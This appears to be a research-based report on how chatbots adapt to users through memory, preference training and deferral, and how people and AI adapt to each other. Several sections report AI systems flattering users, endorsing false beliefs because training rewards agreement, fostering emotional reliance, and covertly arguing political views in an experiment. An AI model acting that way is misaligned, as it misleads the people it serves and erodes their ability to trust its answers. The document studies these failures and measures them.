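| Retraining on many users' feedback | Weights that serve everyone | Until the next version of the model |

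Within a conversation, the product sends the model the earlier messages along with each new one. If the insurance analyst explains her firm's claim codes at the start of a chat, the model receives that explanation with each later request in that chat. The model's weights stay the same, so she has to explain the codes again in a new chat unless the product has saved them.

She can avoid this by writing custom instructions. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes them as direct guidance about what ChatGPT should know and how it should respond. They are easy to check, but she has to know what she wants and remember to revise them. If she writes "keep everything under a page" with claims reports in mind, the chatbot will also receive that instruction when she asks it to explain her pension.

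### Following one allergy through memory

Memory is supposed to spare people this work. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks a chatbot to polish an email that happens to mention a peanut allergy. When the user asks for a Thai dish in a later chat, the chatbot suggests pad thai with crushed peanuts. A memory system has to get four steps right to prevent this.

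The first is *extraction*, in which a program picks out what is worth keeping from the conversation. The program may miss details that the user mentions only in passing. Feng and colleagues gave 16 systems conversations with invented users and then asked direct questions such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" One system, Mem0, which stores short facts from conversations, answered 98% of these questions correctly when the user had stated the preference outright, but only 31% when the preference came up incidentally in another task. The questions were the same in both cases, so most of the drop probably comes from extraction.

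A program can also extract false information about a user. According to *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's chatbot Gemini might find a receipt for heavy metal concert tickets and conclude that the user likes heavy metal, when the tickets were a present for a brother.

The second step is *storage*. The system should keep the allergy for years but drop "I'm in Singapore" when the trip ends. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a chatbot that fails to do this and recommends takeaway food in Singapore to someone who has gone home. People also differ in what they want kept. *Personalize-then-Store* (2026) describes a user who plans a honeymoon over many chats but asks for recipes only in passing. A system that stored everything about both topics would fill up with old recipes.

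In the third step, *retrieval*, the system searches its notes for those relevant to the new request. A common method converts the request and each note into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the notes whose numbers are closest to the request's. "Recommend a Thai dish" may be closer to "enjoys spicy food" than to "allergic to peanuts". If the system retrieves nine notes and the allergy ranks tenth, the model's input won't include the allergy.

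Finally, in *insertion*, the product adds the retrieved notes to the prompt. The model may still ignore them. Even the best of the 16 systems acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall, and the systems did worst on preferences related to health and therapy. The model may also give a note too much weight. Venkatachary describes a coffee lover who asks for an itinerary for a trip to Australia and gets one built around coffee shops.

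Researchers disagree about which step causes most failures. In *DynamicMem*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced over 93% of failures to what the memory retrieved rather than to the model that wrote the answer. Their invented users left clues across 16 apps over 15 months, whereas each preference in Feng's test appeared in a single passage. Some of the failures to act in Feng's test were probably retrieval failures too, because a system may find a user's allergy when asked about allergies but miss it when asked about Thai food.

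That can't explain all of the failures. Some of Feng's systems, including the best one, had no separate memory and received the whole history in the prompt. They still sometimes recommended the peanuts, even though the prompt included the allergy.

### Memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

| In late 2026 | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can draw on | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps | Saved topics, separate memories for each project and, on paid plans, searches of past chats | Custom instructions, past chats and connected Google apps |
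| How it keeps up to date | A background process revises a summary of the user | Claude saves and changes topics during a chat | Gemini looks up personal information when a question seems to need it |
| What the user can do | Correct the summary, delete memories and see some of the sources behind an answer | Read, edit or delete each topic, or turn memory off for one chat | Choose which apps to connect and correct mistakes in a chat |

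ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in April 2024, mostly saved things when the user gave a strong cue such as "remember". In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls *dreaming*. According to OpenAI, the 2026 version can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over.

Claude does not save sensitive topics, including health, to memory unless the user turns on a setting that allows it, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. A user with a peanut allergy who leaves the setting off might have to mention the allergy again in every chat. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* uses a gluten allergy as its example of something a user might want to add to memory.

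Two colleagues can get different results from the same product because their settings differ. Claude's memory is on by default for each member in most organisations created since 31 October 2026, but in older organisations each member has to turn it on.

Gemini can connect to a user's email and photos through a feature called Personal Intelligence, but the connections are off until the user turns them on. Google describes the feature as a beta for adults with personal accounts and does not offer it in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Nigeria.

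Deleting a conversation may not delete what the product stored from it. Claude keeps memory entries after the user deletes the chat they came from, and ChatGPT may keep a separate saved memory. Corrections can also fail. In Venkatachary's example, a user tells Gemini "I don't usually eat steak" and gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later.

### Training on one user or on everyone

A developer could also train a model on the analyst's own reports, either by making a private copy or, more cheaply, by adding a small set of weights that only she uses. The model might then write in her style without any notes in its prompt. But twenty reports is a small training set, and if most of them concerned floods, the model might start mentioning water damage in reports about fires. She also couldn't delete that habit from a settings page, as she can with a stored note.

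Retraining a shared model uses feedback from many people. In one standard method, people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer, and a *reward model* learns to score answers so that the scores predict their choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

A reward model gives each answer a score. If answer A scores 1 point more than answer B, the model predicts that people will choose A over B about 73% of the time. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers with high scores.

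Training a chatbot on many users' combined preferences fits it to users in general, which may make it worse for some of them. If 60% of users prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, a reward model with no information about the user will score short answers about 0.4 higher, since that difference predicts a 60% preference. Training for the highest score then pushes the chatbot towards short answers for everybody. It can also push the chatbot towards sycophancy if people tend to choose answers that flatter them.

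Companies use different data for this training. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts if the user leaves "Improve the model for everyone" on, but by default it does not use content from business accounts. Google does not train Gemini directly on people's email inboxes or photo libraries, according to Venkatachary, but it does train on prompts, answers, and the excerpts and inferences that Gemini used to produce those answers.

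### What an edit reveals

Many preferences are hard to put into words, so a system may have to infer them from what people do. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) treats each correction to a draft as evidence of the user's preferences. It measures the user's editing effort by *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the AI's draft into the user's version.

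Suppose the chatbot writes "The claim was settled on 4 May" and the analyst changes it to "Claim settled 4 May". Counting whole words and ignoring capitals, she has deleted three words, so the edit distance is 3. She may like short sentences everywhere, or only in tables, or she may have been making this line fit on the page. The system can't tell which from one edit. If she makes the same change in twenty tables and never in a letter, the system can reasonably infer that she wants short sentences in tables.

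Preferences often depend on context. In the 2024 experiments, the user's preferences varied with the source of the document, and the AI was not told the source. GPT-4 played the user, following hidden preferences, so its edits were probably more consistent than a busy person's.

A falling edit distance may mean that the system has learned, or that the analyst has stopped reading the drafts closely. In the second case, a system that treats unedited text as approved would learn to repeat its own mistakes.

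People's choices between answers are also noisy evidence of their preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. They favoured the same answer both times in 68% of all comparisons, and in 74% of the comparisons where they had first called one answer much better. A system that updates its model of a user after a single choice will therefore often be learning from random variation.

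### Learning when to defer to a person

An AI can adapt to a person's abilities as well as her tastes. In *learning to defer*, a system learns which cases to decide itself and which to hand to a person. The simplest rule is to hand over a case when the person is more likely than the AI to get it right.

To apply this rule to a particular analyst, the system needs to estimate her accuracy on each kind of case. A simple estimate is (cases right + 1) / (cases seen + 2), which starts at 50% and moves towards her actual record as she sees more cases. The records below are invented.

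| Kind of claim | Analyst's record | Her estimated accuracy | Chatbot's estimated accuracy | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 18 of 20 right | 86% | 97% | Chatbot |
| Two insurers | 9 of 10 right | 83% | 60% | Analyst |

A less experienced colleague who had got only 3 of 10 two-insurer claims right would have an estimated accuracy of 33%, so the same system would not give him claims of that kind.

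Getting enough evidence is difficult. With only ten two-insurer claims, the analyst's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 98%. The system also needs the correct decision for each claim, which may take months to emerge. Once the system handles all the routine claims itself, it gets no new evidence of how well she does them, even though she may be losing the skill.

Few systems model the person in this much detail. Only ten of the fifty works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed represented uncertainty about the person, and most of those ten relied on broad traits, questionnaires or how often people accepted the AI's advice.

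### A robot that estimates how willing its partner is to change

A system that always follows a person's preferences may help her do the job badly. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, studied this problem with a robot and a person carrying a table through a door. The robot can face toward the door or away from it. Facing the door works better because it gives the robot's sensor a clear view, but a person who doesn't know about the sensor may prefer that the robot face away.

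The robot starts by trying to turn the table its own way. If the person tries to turn it the other way, the table doesn't move. In the model, a person who has seen the robot's plan switches to it with probability α, her *adaptability*. An α of 0 means she never switches, and an α of 1 means she switches immediately.

The robot estimates α by assigning probabilities to five possible values and updating them after each move. If the person sticks to her plan, it multiplies each value's probability by 1 minus that value, and if she switches, it multiplies the probability by the value itself. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. The table shows the calculation without the model's small allowance for random moves.

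| What the person does after seeing the robot's plan | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | Average α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.50 |
| Sticks to her plan once | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0.25 |
| Sticks to her plan twice | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 0% | 0.17 |
| Switches at the first chance | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0.75 |

The robot weighs how likely the person is to switch to its plan against how much better that plan is. It persists if the person seems likely to switch and otherwise gives way.

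Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the model online with 69 people, who clicked buttons and watched videos of the table turning. Everyone in the analysis had initially preferred the worse plan. Of those with the robot that estimated adaptability, 57% switched to the better plan, compared with 26% of those whose robot had learned their preference by swapping roles with them. People also rated the adaptive robot more trustworthy than one that never gave way, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048).

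The robot has to remember enough of the interaction to judge people correctly. In a pilot study, the model assumed that people considered only the previous move, and in 23% of cases the person and the robot kept switching plans at the same moment, like two pedestrians trying to pass each other. In the main experiment, the model used the last three moves.

The researchers expected that, with repetition, stubborn participants would come to trust a robot that gave way to them and would then become more willing to adapt. An experiment in which 43 people repeated the task did not support this. In another experiment, people who had refused to adapt when carrying the table were also less likely to adapt when passing the robot in a corridor, so adaptability may be partly a stable trait.

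*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports that mutual adaptation also improved performance in other tasks, with similar levels of trust. This approach depends on the robot being able to tell which plan is better. A chatbot may be able to tell that a table suits the analyst's figures better than a paragraph, and could suggest one before deferring to her. But it can't tell in the same way which tone she should take with her manager.

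### Tests on simulated users

Most tests of memory over many sessions use language models to play the users, because real histories are private and slow to collect. In *MultiSessionCollab*, Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) created 100 such users, each with three preferences about how an AI should work with them, such as wanting step-by-step explanations. With an AI's help, each user solved 20 problems from each of five question sets, one problem per session. The sets covered mathematics, logic, medicine and general knowledge.

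After each session, the AI wrote notes on what it had learned about the user's preferences and received them in the next session. The table shows the percentage of problems solved across all sessions.

| Model | Without memory | With memory | With memory and training in writing notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 36.2% | 35.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.0% | 35.5% | 36.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.4% | 45.5% | Not tested |
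| Llama-3.3-70B | 41.8% | 46.4% | Not tested |

Memory helped the larger models more, and it slightly hurt the smallest model until it was trained to write better notes. With Llama-3.3-70B, memory also reduced how often users had to repeat a preference, from 3.0 to 2.0 times per session. The drop was fastest over the first five sessions.

The test favours memory because its simulated users complained and refused to use correct information when the AI presented it in a way they disliked. A real analyst would complain about a long explanation but still use the correct figure in it. Mehri and colleagues chose this design to isolate the effect of following preferences, but it probably makes the gain in problems solved larger than real users would see.

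A longer record of a user doesn't always help an AI system adapt to them. Xie and colleagues tested five memory systems as the records of ten invented users grew from 3 months to 15. The systems became worse at describing each user's current life and no better at using stored information to carry out tasks. None could both keep the facts that were still true and replace those that had changed.

ChatGPT's memory has improved on OpenAI's own tests. Its score for recalling facts rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and its score for following preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. These tests measure whether ChatGPT uses the information it has about a user, and people may not always want it to.

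### Tests on people

Mehri and colleagues also had 19 people work with two versions of an AI, one with memory and one without, in three consecutive sessions. Some only wrote code, while others did a mix of writing, mathematics and coding.

| Median turns per conversation | Session 1 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, with memory | 8 | 6 |
| Coding, without memory | 8 | 10 |
| Mixed tasks, with memory | 6 | 4 |
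| Mixed tasks, without memory | 8 | 8 |

Participants were also more satisfied with the version with memory. But they were acting out preferences the researchers had assigned, and the study took only about an hour and a half. Some participants found that the AI was worse at applying their preferences when the type of task changed, and that restating a preference worked better than relying on the AI to remember it.

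People were less impressed by personalised answers when the questions were their own. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people supplied questions from their ChatGPT histories and built profiles of themselves. An AI answered each question with and without the profile, and the person chose between the two answers without being told to favour the personalised one.

| Instruction to the AI | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | No preference |
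|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Preferences also varied by model. Under the middle instruction, people preferred the answers with memory from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, but preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without memory by 59.5% to 30.7%. The study used questions on which memory substantially changed the answer, so the results describe cases where personalisation was conspicuous. It also covered single answers, so it did not measure the time people save by not explaining themselves again.

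Automatic judges chose the personalised answers much more often than people did. This is a reason to be careful with the simulated tests, which often rely on such judges. In Feng's test, for example, a language model decided whether an answer took account of a preference. It could correctly decide that the coffee-shop tour of Australia did so, even though the traveller would hate the tour.

### Why a better model can hurt a practised user

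Memory carries over when a developer replaces the model, but the user's knowledge of the old model's mistakes may not. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, call an update *compatible* if it preserves what users have learned to trust. Their measure is:

compatibility = cases both models get right / cases the old model got right

Suppose the analyst's old chatbot was right on 80 of 100 claims and its replacement is right on 85. The new chatbot is right on only 72 of the 80 claims the old one got right, so compatibility is 72 / 80 = 0.90. It fixes 13 of the old chatbot's 20 errors and introduces 8 new ones.

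Those 8 errors are in the claims she had learned to accept without checking. If she knows exactly where the old model fails, she does those 20 claims herself, getting 90% of them right, and accepts its answers on the other 80.

| | Old model | New model, old habits | New model, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims she accepts from the chatbot | 80 | 80 | 85 |
| Of those, right | 80 | 72 | 85 |
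| Claims she does herself | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Of those, right on average | 18 | 18 | 13.5 |
| Total right | 98 | 90 | 98.5 |

When an updated model gets 85 claims right instead of 80, a user who accepts all its answers also goes from 80 right to 85. A practised user, who had learned where the old model failed, gets 8 fewer right than before until she learns where the new one fails. She loses more because she was getting more out of the old model, and even after relearning she gains only half a claim over her earlier results.

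Bansal and colleagues found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. They proposed a training objective that adds a penalty for errors on cases the old model got right. A heavier penalty can make the new model more compatible but less accurate overall. In some cases, they could make an update more compatible while keeping it more accurate than the old model.

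Compatibility is harder to measure for a chatbot that writes reports, because a draft can be partly right. But an insurer could keep a hundred old claims with known correct outcomes and run them through each new version of the chatbot. It could then warn its analysts about any new errors before they accept similar errors in their own work.

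## What happens when people and AI adapt to each other?

Suppose the insurance analyst wrongly believes that customers who file late are usually lying. She gives a thumbs-up to drafts that support this belief and a thumbs-down to drafts that cast doubt on it. The chatbot saves a note that she takes a hard line on late claims, and the developer uses her ratings, along with millions of others, to train the next model. Later drafts then support her belief more often. She treats this as evidence and becomes more certain, so she is even less likely to give a thumbs-up to a draft that casts doubt on it.

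The steps in this loop run at different speeds. Memory can change her next chat, but her ratings affect only later models and count for very little among everyone else's. Most studies examine one step at a time, so the evidence for the whole loop is weaker than the evidence for its parts.

### How training amplifies agreement

Training on many users' preferences pushes a chatbot towards answers that score highly with a reward model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this training makes a chatbot more likely to endorse a user's false belief. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In their idealised version, training changes the chance of each answer as follows:

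new chance = old chance × e^(β × R), rescaled so that all the chances add up to 100%

R is the answer's score, and β is how hard the developer pushes the model towards high scores.

In a hypothetical example, a user states a false belief. Before training on raters' preferences, the model agrees with her 40% of the time and corrects her the other 60%. If 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, the reward model scores it about 0.4 higher than the correction.

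| Strength of training (β) | Chance of agreeing, if 60% of raters prefer agreement | Chance of agreeing, if 60% prefer the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 31% |
| 2 | 60% | 23% |
| 5 | 84% | 8% |

Training on raters' preferences can turn a mild preference into a strong tendency in the model. The same training would reduce sycophancy if raters mildly preferred corrections.

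Training can make a model agree with a false belief more often even when agreeing answers score lower on average than the correction. Suppose there are ten equally likely ways of agreeing. Nine of them beat the correction with 60% of raters, and the tenth is dangerous advice that loses to it with 99%. The ten agreeing answers score slightly lower than the correction on average, but training at β = 1 still raises the chance of agreeing from 40% to 47%, because the model gives the dangerous answer less often and the other nine more often. The increase is smaller for a model that almost never agreed with the false belief before training. At β = 1, a 1% chance of agreeing becomes only 1.5%.

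Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge. A language model then wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it for each prompt. The reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers increased, the chosen answer endorsed the mistake more often on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often on the others. These reward models were open-source, and those used for commercial chatbots may favour agreement on a different share of prompts.

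Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the 60% example, a penalty of about 0.4 would cancel the advantage of agreeing and leave the chance at 40%. The developer would need a program that recognises both the false belief and the agreement, which is hard when a user only hints at what she thinks. The researchers proved that this penalty is the smallest change that stops training from increasing sycophancy, but did not train a model with it.

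Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared beliefs matter much, sycophancy should be worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. This is worrying because users who press a thumbs-up button are rating answers to their own questions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

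The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, and it relied on the users' reactions. In its first statement, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time (quoted in Willison, 2025).

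The case fits the theory well, but OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up data contributed. The loop also ended within days because people complained about the flattery, though a milder shift might have lasted longer.

### What a record of the user adds

A chatbot can also become more agreeable to one person without any retraining. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for their ordinary questions for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, with and without a student's chat history in the prompt.

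The ten conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and in each case the forum's members had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Jain and colleagues counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done something wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without any history | Change with the full conversations (percentage points) | Change with a memory profile (percentage points) |
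|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The memory profiles were short summaries of the conversations, with an instruction to personalise the answer. That instruction may have mattered more than anything the models learned about the students. Some of the increase in sycophancy had nothing to do with the user, since unrelated conversations from a public dataset raised it by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini.

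GPT-5.1 was the newest of the five, and its result suggests that a chatbot can use a person's history without flattering them more. But *Recalling Too Well* (2026), which tested three popular memory systems, also found that memory may increase sycophancy. Developers therefore have to check each combination of model and memory system.

Jain and colleagues also asked two of the models to explain political issues. The explanations moved closer to a student's views only when the model could work out those views from the conversations, and then by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. The study compared answers with and without two weeks of history, so it can't show whether sycophancy keeps growing as the history gets longer.

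### Surer but no closer to the truth

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested how agreeable evidence affects users. They asked 557 people to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two.

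In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. A chatbot built on GPT-5.1 then gave them another example. Batista and Griffiths randomly assigned participants to different versions of the chatbot.

| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
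| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| By default, with no instruction on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A perfectly logical person could fall into this trap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the narrow rule allows 10 sequences and the true rule allows those 10 and 90 more. Someone who thinks the two rules are equally likely sees an example that fits both. If she assumes the chatbot picked it at random from all the sequences allowed by whichever rule is correct, the example is ten times as probable under the narrow rule (1 in 10) as under the true one (1 in 100). Her confidence in the narrow rule then rises from 50% to 91%, and to 99% after a second such example.

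The chatbot chose both examples because they fitted her guess, so they gave her no evidence that it was right. A random example that followed the true rule would have had a 90% chance of disproving her guess. That probably explains why people who saw random examples lost so much confidence. About 70% of them still failed to find the rule, but they had good reason to doubt their answers.

More people dropped out when the examples were random. About 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose chatbot confirmed their guesses. If the people who left were stuck, the 29.5% figure is too high. Counting them all as failures would lower it to about 25%, still far above the rate with the default chatbot. The task was a five-minute puzzle with nothing at stake, and people may be harder to mislead about things they know well.

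The loop continues if users prefer the chatbot that misled them. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises research by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic answers made people less willing to repair a conflict but more trusting of the AI. One participant in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) brought a mistaken theory to a chatbot designed to be less sycophantic. The chatbot pointed to a different problem, and she rated it as unreliable because she still believed her theory. Another participant did worse with a highly sycophantic chatbot and blamed his own questions. Training a chatbot on ratings like these would reward sycophancy.

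### A bias that grows on its way through an AI

An AI can also pass on a mistake without being sycophantic. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

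The researchers trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it labeled 65% of new sets "more sad". Other people then judged faces, saw the program's answer and decided whether to change their own.

| Who judged the faces | Share judged "more sad" |
|---|---|
| The original participants | 53% |
| The program trained on their answers | 65% |
| New participants before seeing the program's answers | 50% |
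| New participants, first block with the program | 51% |
| New participants, last block with the program | 61% |

The figures for the new participants count only the answers they gave before seeing the program's answer for each set of faces. They had therefore picked up the program's bias and were applying it on their own. People who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased.

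The program exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. If answers are random except that 53% of them are "sad", a program that always predicts "sad" will be right 53% of the time, while one that predicts "sad" 53% of the time will be right only about 50% of the time. When Glickman and Sharot trained the program on random labels of this kind, it classified every set as sad. When the labels were accurate and had the same slight tilt toward "sad", it did not exaggerate the tilt.

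This experiment comes closest of these to a complete loop, but different people took part at each stage. Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the program on the second group's answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bias would have kept growing. People judging blurred impressions of faces also have little to check their answers against, whereas the analyst can open the claim file.

### Four weeks of daily conversation

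People may also become attached to an AI. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of the model Llama 3.1 that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in getting to know the user. Participants talked to their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

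In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because people had come to find the warm versions less engaging and the cold ones more engaging. They found the two kinds equally helpful throughout.

As a measure of attachment, participants rated each week how sad they felt when conversations ended. Those with warm versions of the AI averaged 6 points higher. The sadness grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, yet they felt less understood by the AI over time. Warm versions also left people more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, but this effect did not appear among people who had only one conversation.

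Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They found this in 23% of people and estimate that it affects one extra person for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one. A trend based on four weekly ratings is noisy, so some people probably fell into the 23% by chance. The randomised comparison between warm and cold versions is more reliable than that percentage.

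The month of conversations with warm rather than cold versions had no detectable effect on loneliness, depression, anxiety or general wellbeing. Access to the person's earlier chats made little difference to most results. People thought the warm versions were more personalised even when they had no access to earlier chats.

These versions did not adapt to their users, so the trial shows only how people adapt to AI. But it does suggest how AI's adaptation to people could go wrong. A developer who trained on ratings from first conversations would see an 11-point advantage for warmth and have reason to make the model warmer, but most of that advantage disappears within a month. Early reactions were also a poor guide in OpenAI's case.

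Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran another four-week trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Four of the researchers worked at OpenAI. People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after accounting for their starting levels.

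The trial randomised the topic and whether people typed or spoke, but people chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. Those assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but less dependent on the chatbot. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely. The trial had no comparison group that used no chatbot, so the researchers couldn't say whether ChatGPT or the time of year was responsible.

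### Do small influences add up?

Many warnings about chatbots assume that slight influences accumulate over months. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 people. Some received a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

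Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. If the covert effect had kept growing at the same rate, it would have taken about 85 weeks to match one open conversation.

The effect of an open conversation fades, but it probably remains larger than the effect of covert arguments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. If the effect of the open conversation in the eight-week study faded as much, it would still be about four times that of the covert arguments.

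Covert argument may have been weak because a chatbot that slips an argument into an answer about something else has little room for information. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI persuaded people more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. The AI's advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster, since coached experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

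A lack of resistance doesn't seem to be enough to make AI persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people debated questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, because they thought it couldn't change its mind, and it persuaded them more. Yet covert arguments barely changed anyone's views, even though such low resistance should have made them more effective.

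The eight-week result is good evidence against the idea that a chatbot can quietly change people's minds on a political issue. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, had already argued that the strong effects in experiments were not showing up in the real world. Velez and colleagues suggest this is partly because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. People can still start one themselves by asking it who is right.

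The result is weaker evidence about influences that people encounter more often. The covert chatbot argued only when the policy came up, whereas Glickman and Sharot's participants saw the program's answer 300 times in one experiment. People also hear about economic policy from many other sources, which would weaken any effect a chatbot had.

Sycophancy also pushes in the opposite direction from the covert chatbot. It supports what the user already thinks, so she has no reason to resist, and it may make her more certain without changing her opinion. A survey that asked only which side she was on would miss this effect. To detect it, researchers would need to run a similar eight-week experiment with a chatbot that agreed with people and measure how sure they were.

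### When adapting to each other helps

Mutual adaptation also has measured benefits, mostly in tasks where success can be judged by something other than the user's approval. In a study by Nikolaidis and colleagues, people carried a table with a robot. More of them switched to the better way of carrying it when the robot estimated how willing they were to change than when it had learned to follow their preference. The robot that estimated willingness adapted to the person while pursuing a goal that didn't depend on the person's approval.

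Learning from an AI's answers can also make people more accurate, as may have happened in the credit-rating studies. Glickman and Sharot point out that people's judgements improve when the AI is accurate, although their own participants learned from a biased program.

Some benefits come from saving effort. In Mehri and colleagues' small study, for example, memory shortened coding conversations. The user is the best judge of whether she wants short tables, so the model can learn that from her reactions with little danger. A developer could use her feedback freely for layout and tone, but test the model's factual answers against closed claims, because she is a worse judge of whether late claims are fraudulent.

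### What developers ask of their models

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have written rules against this kind of harm. In its January 2026 constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, Anthropic writes that Claude "should not actively optimize for engagement or reliance". Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who doesn't want to learn programming may be happy for Claude to write their code. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while helping them find support elsewhere.

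OpenAI writes in its equivalent document, the Model Spec, that the assistant exists to "help the user, not flatter them". It also asks its models to support people's ties to the wider world and not to foster emotional reliance at the expense of those ties. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy before OpenAI released the April 2025 update, so a written rule is not evidence that a model follows it. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch.

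Testers could check for flattery by asking a model the same factual question on behalf of users with opposite beliefs. A model that follows the rules should give both users the same facts, with memory on or off. The test should include real histories several months long, since a model that passes with an empty memory can still fail with a full one.

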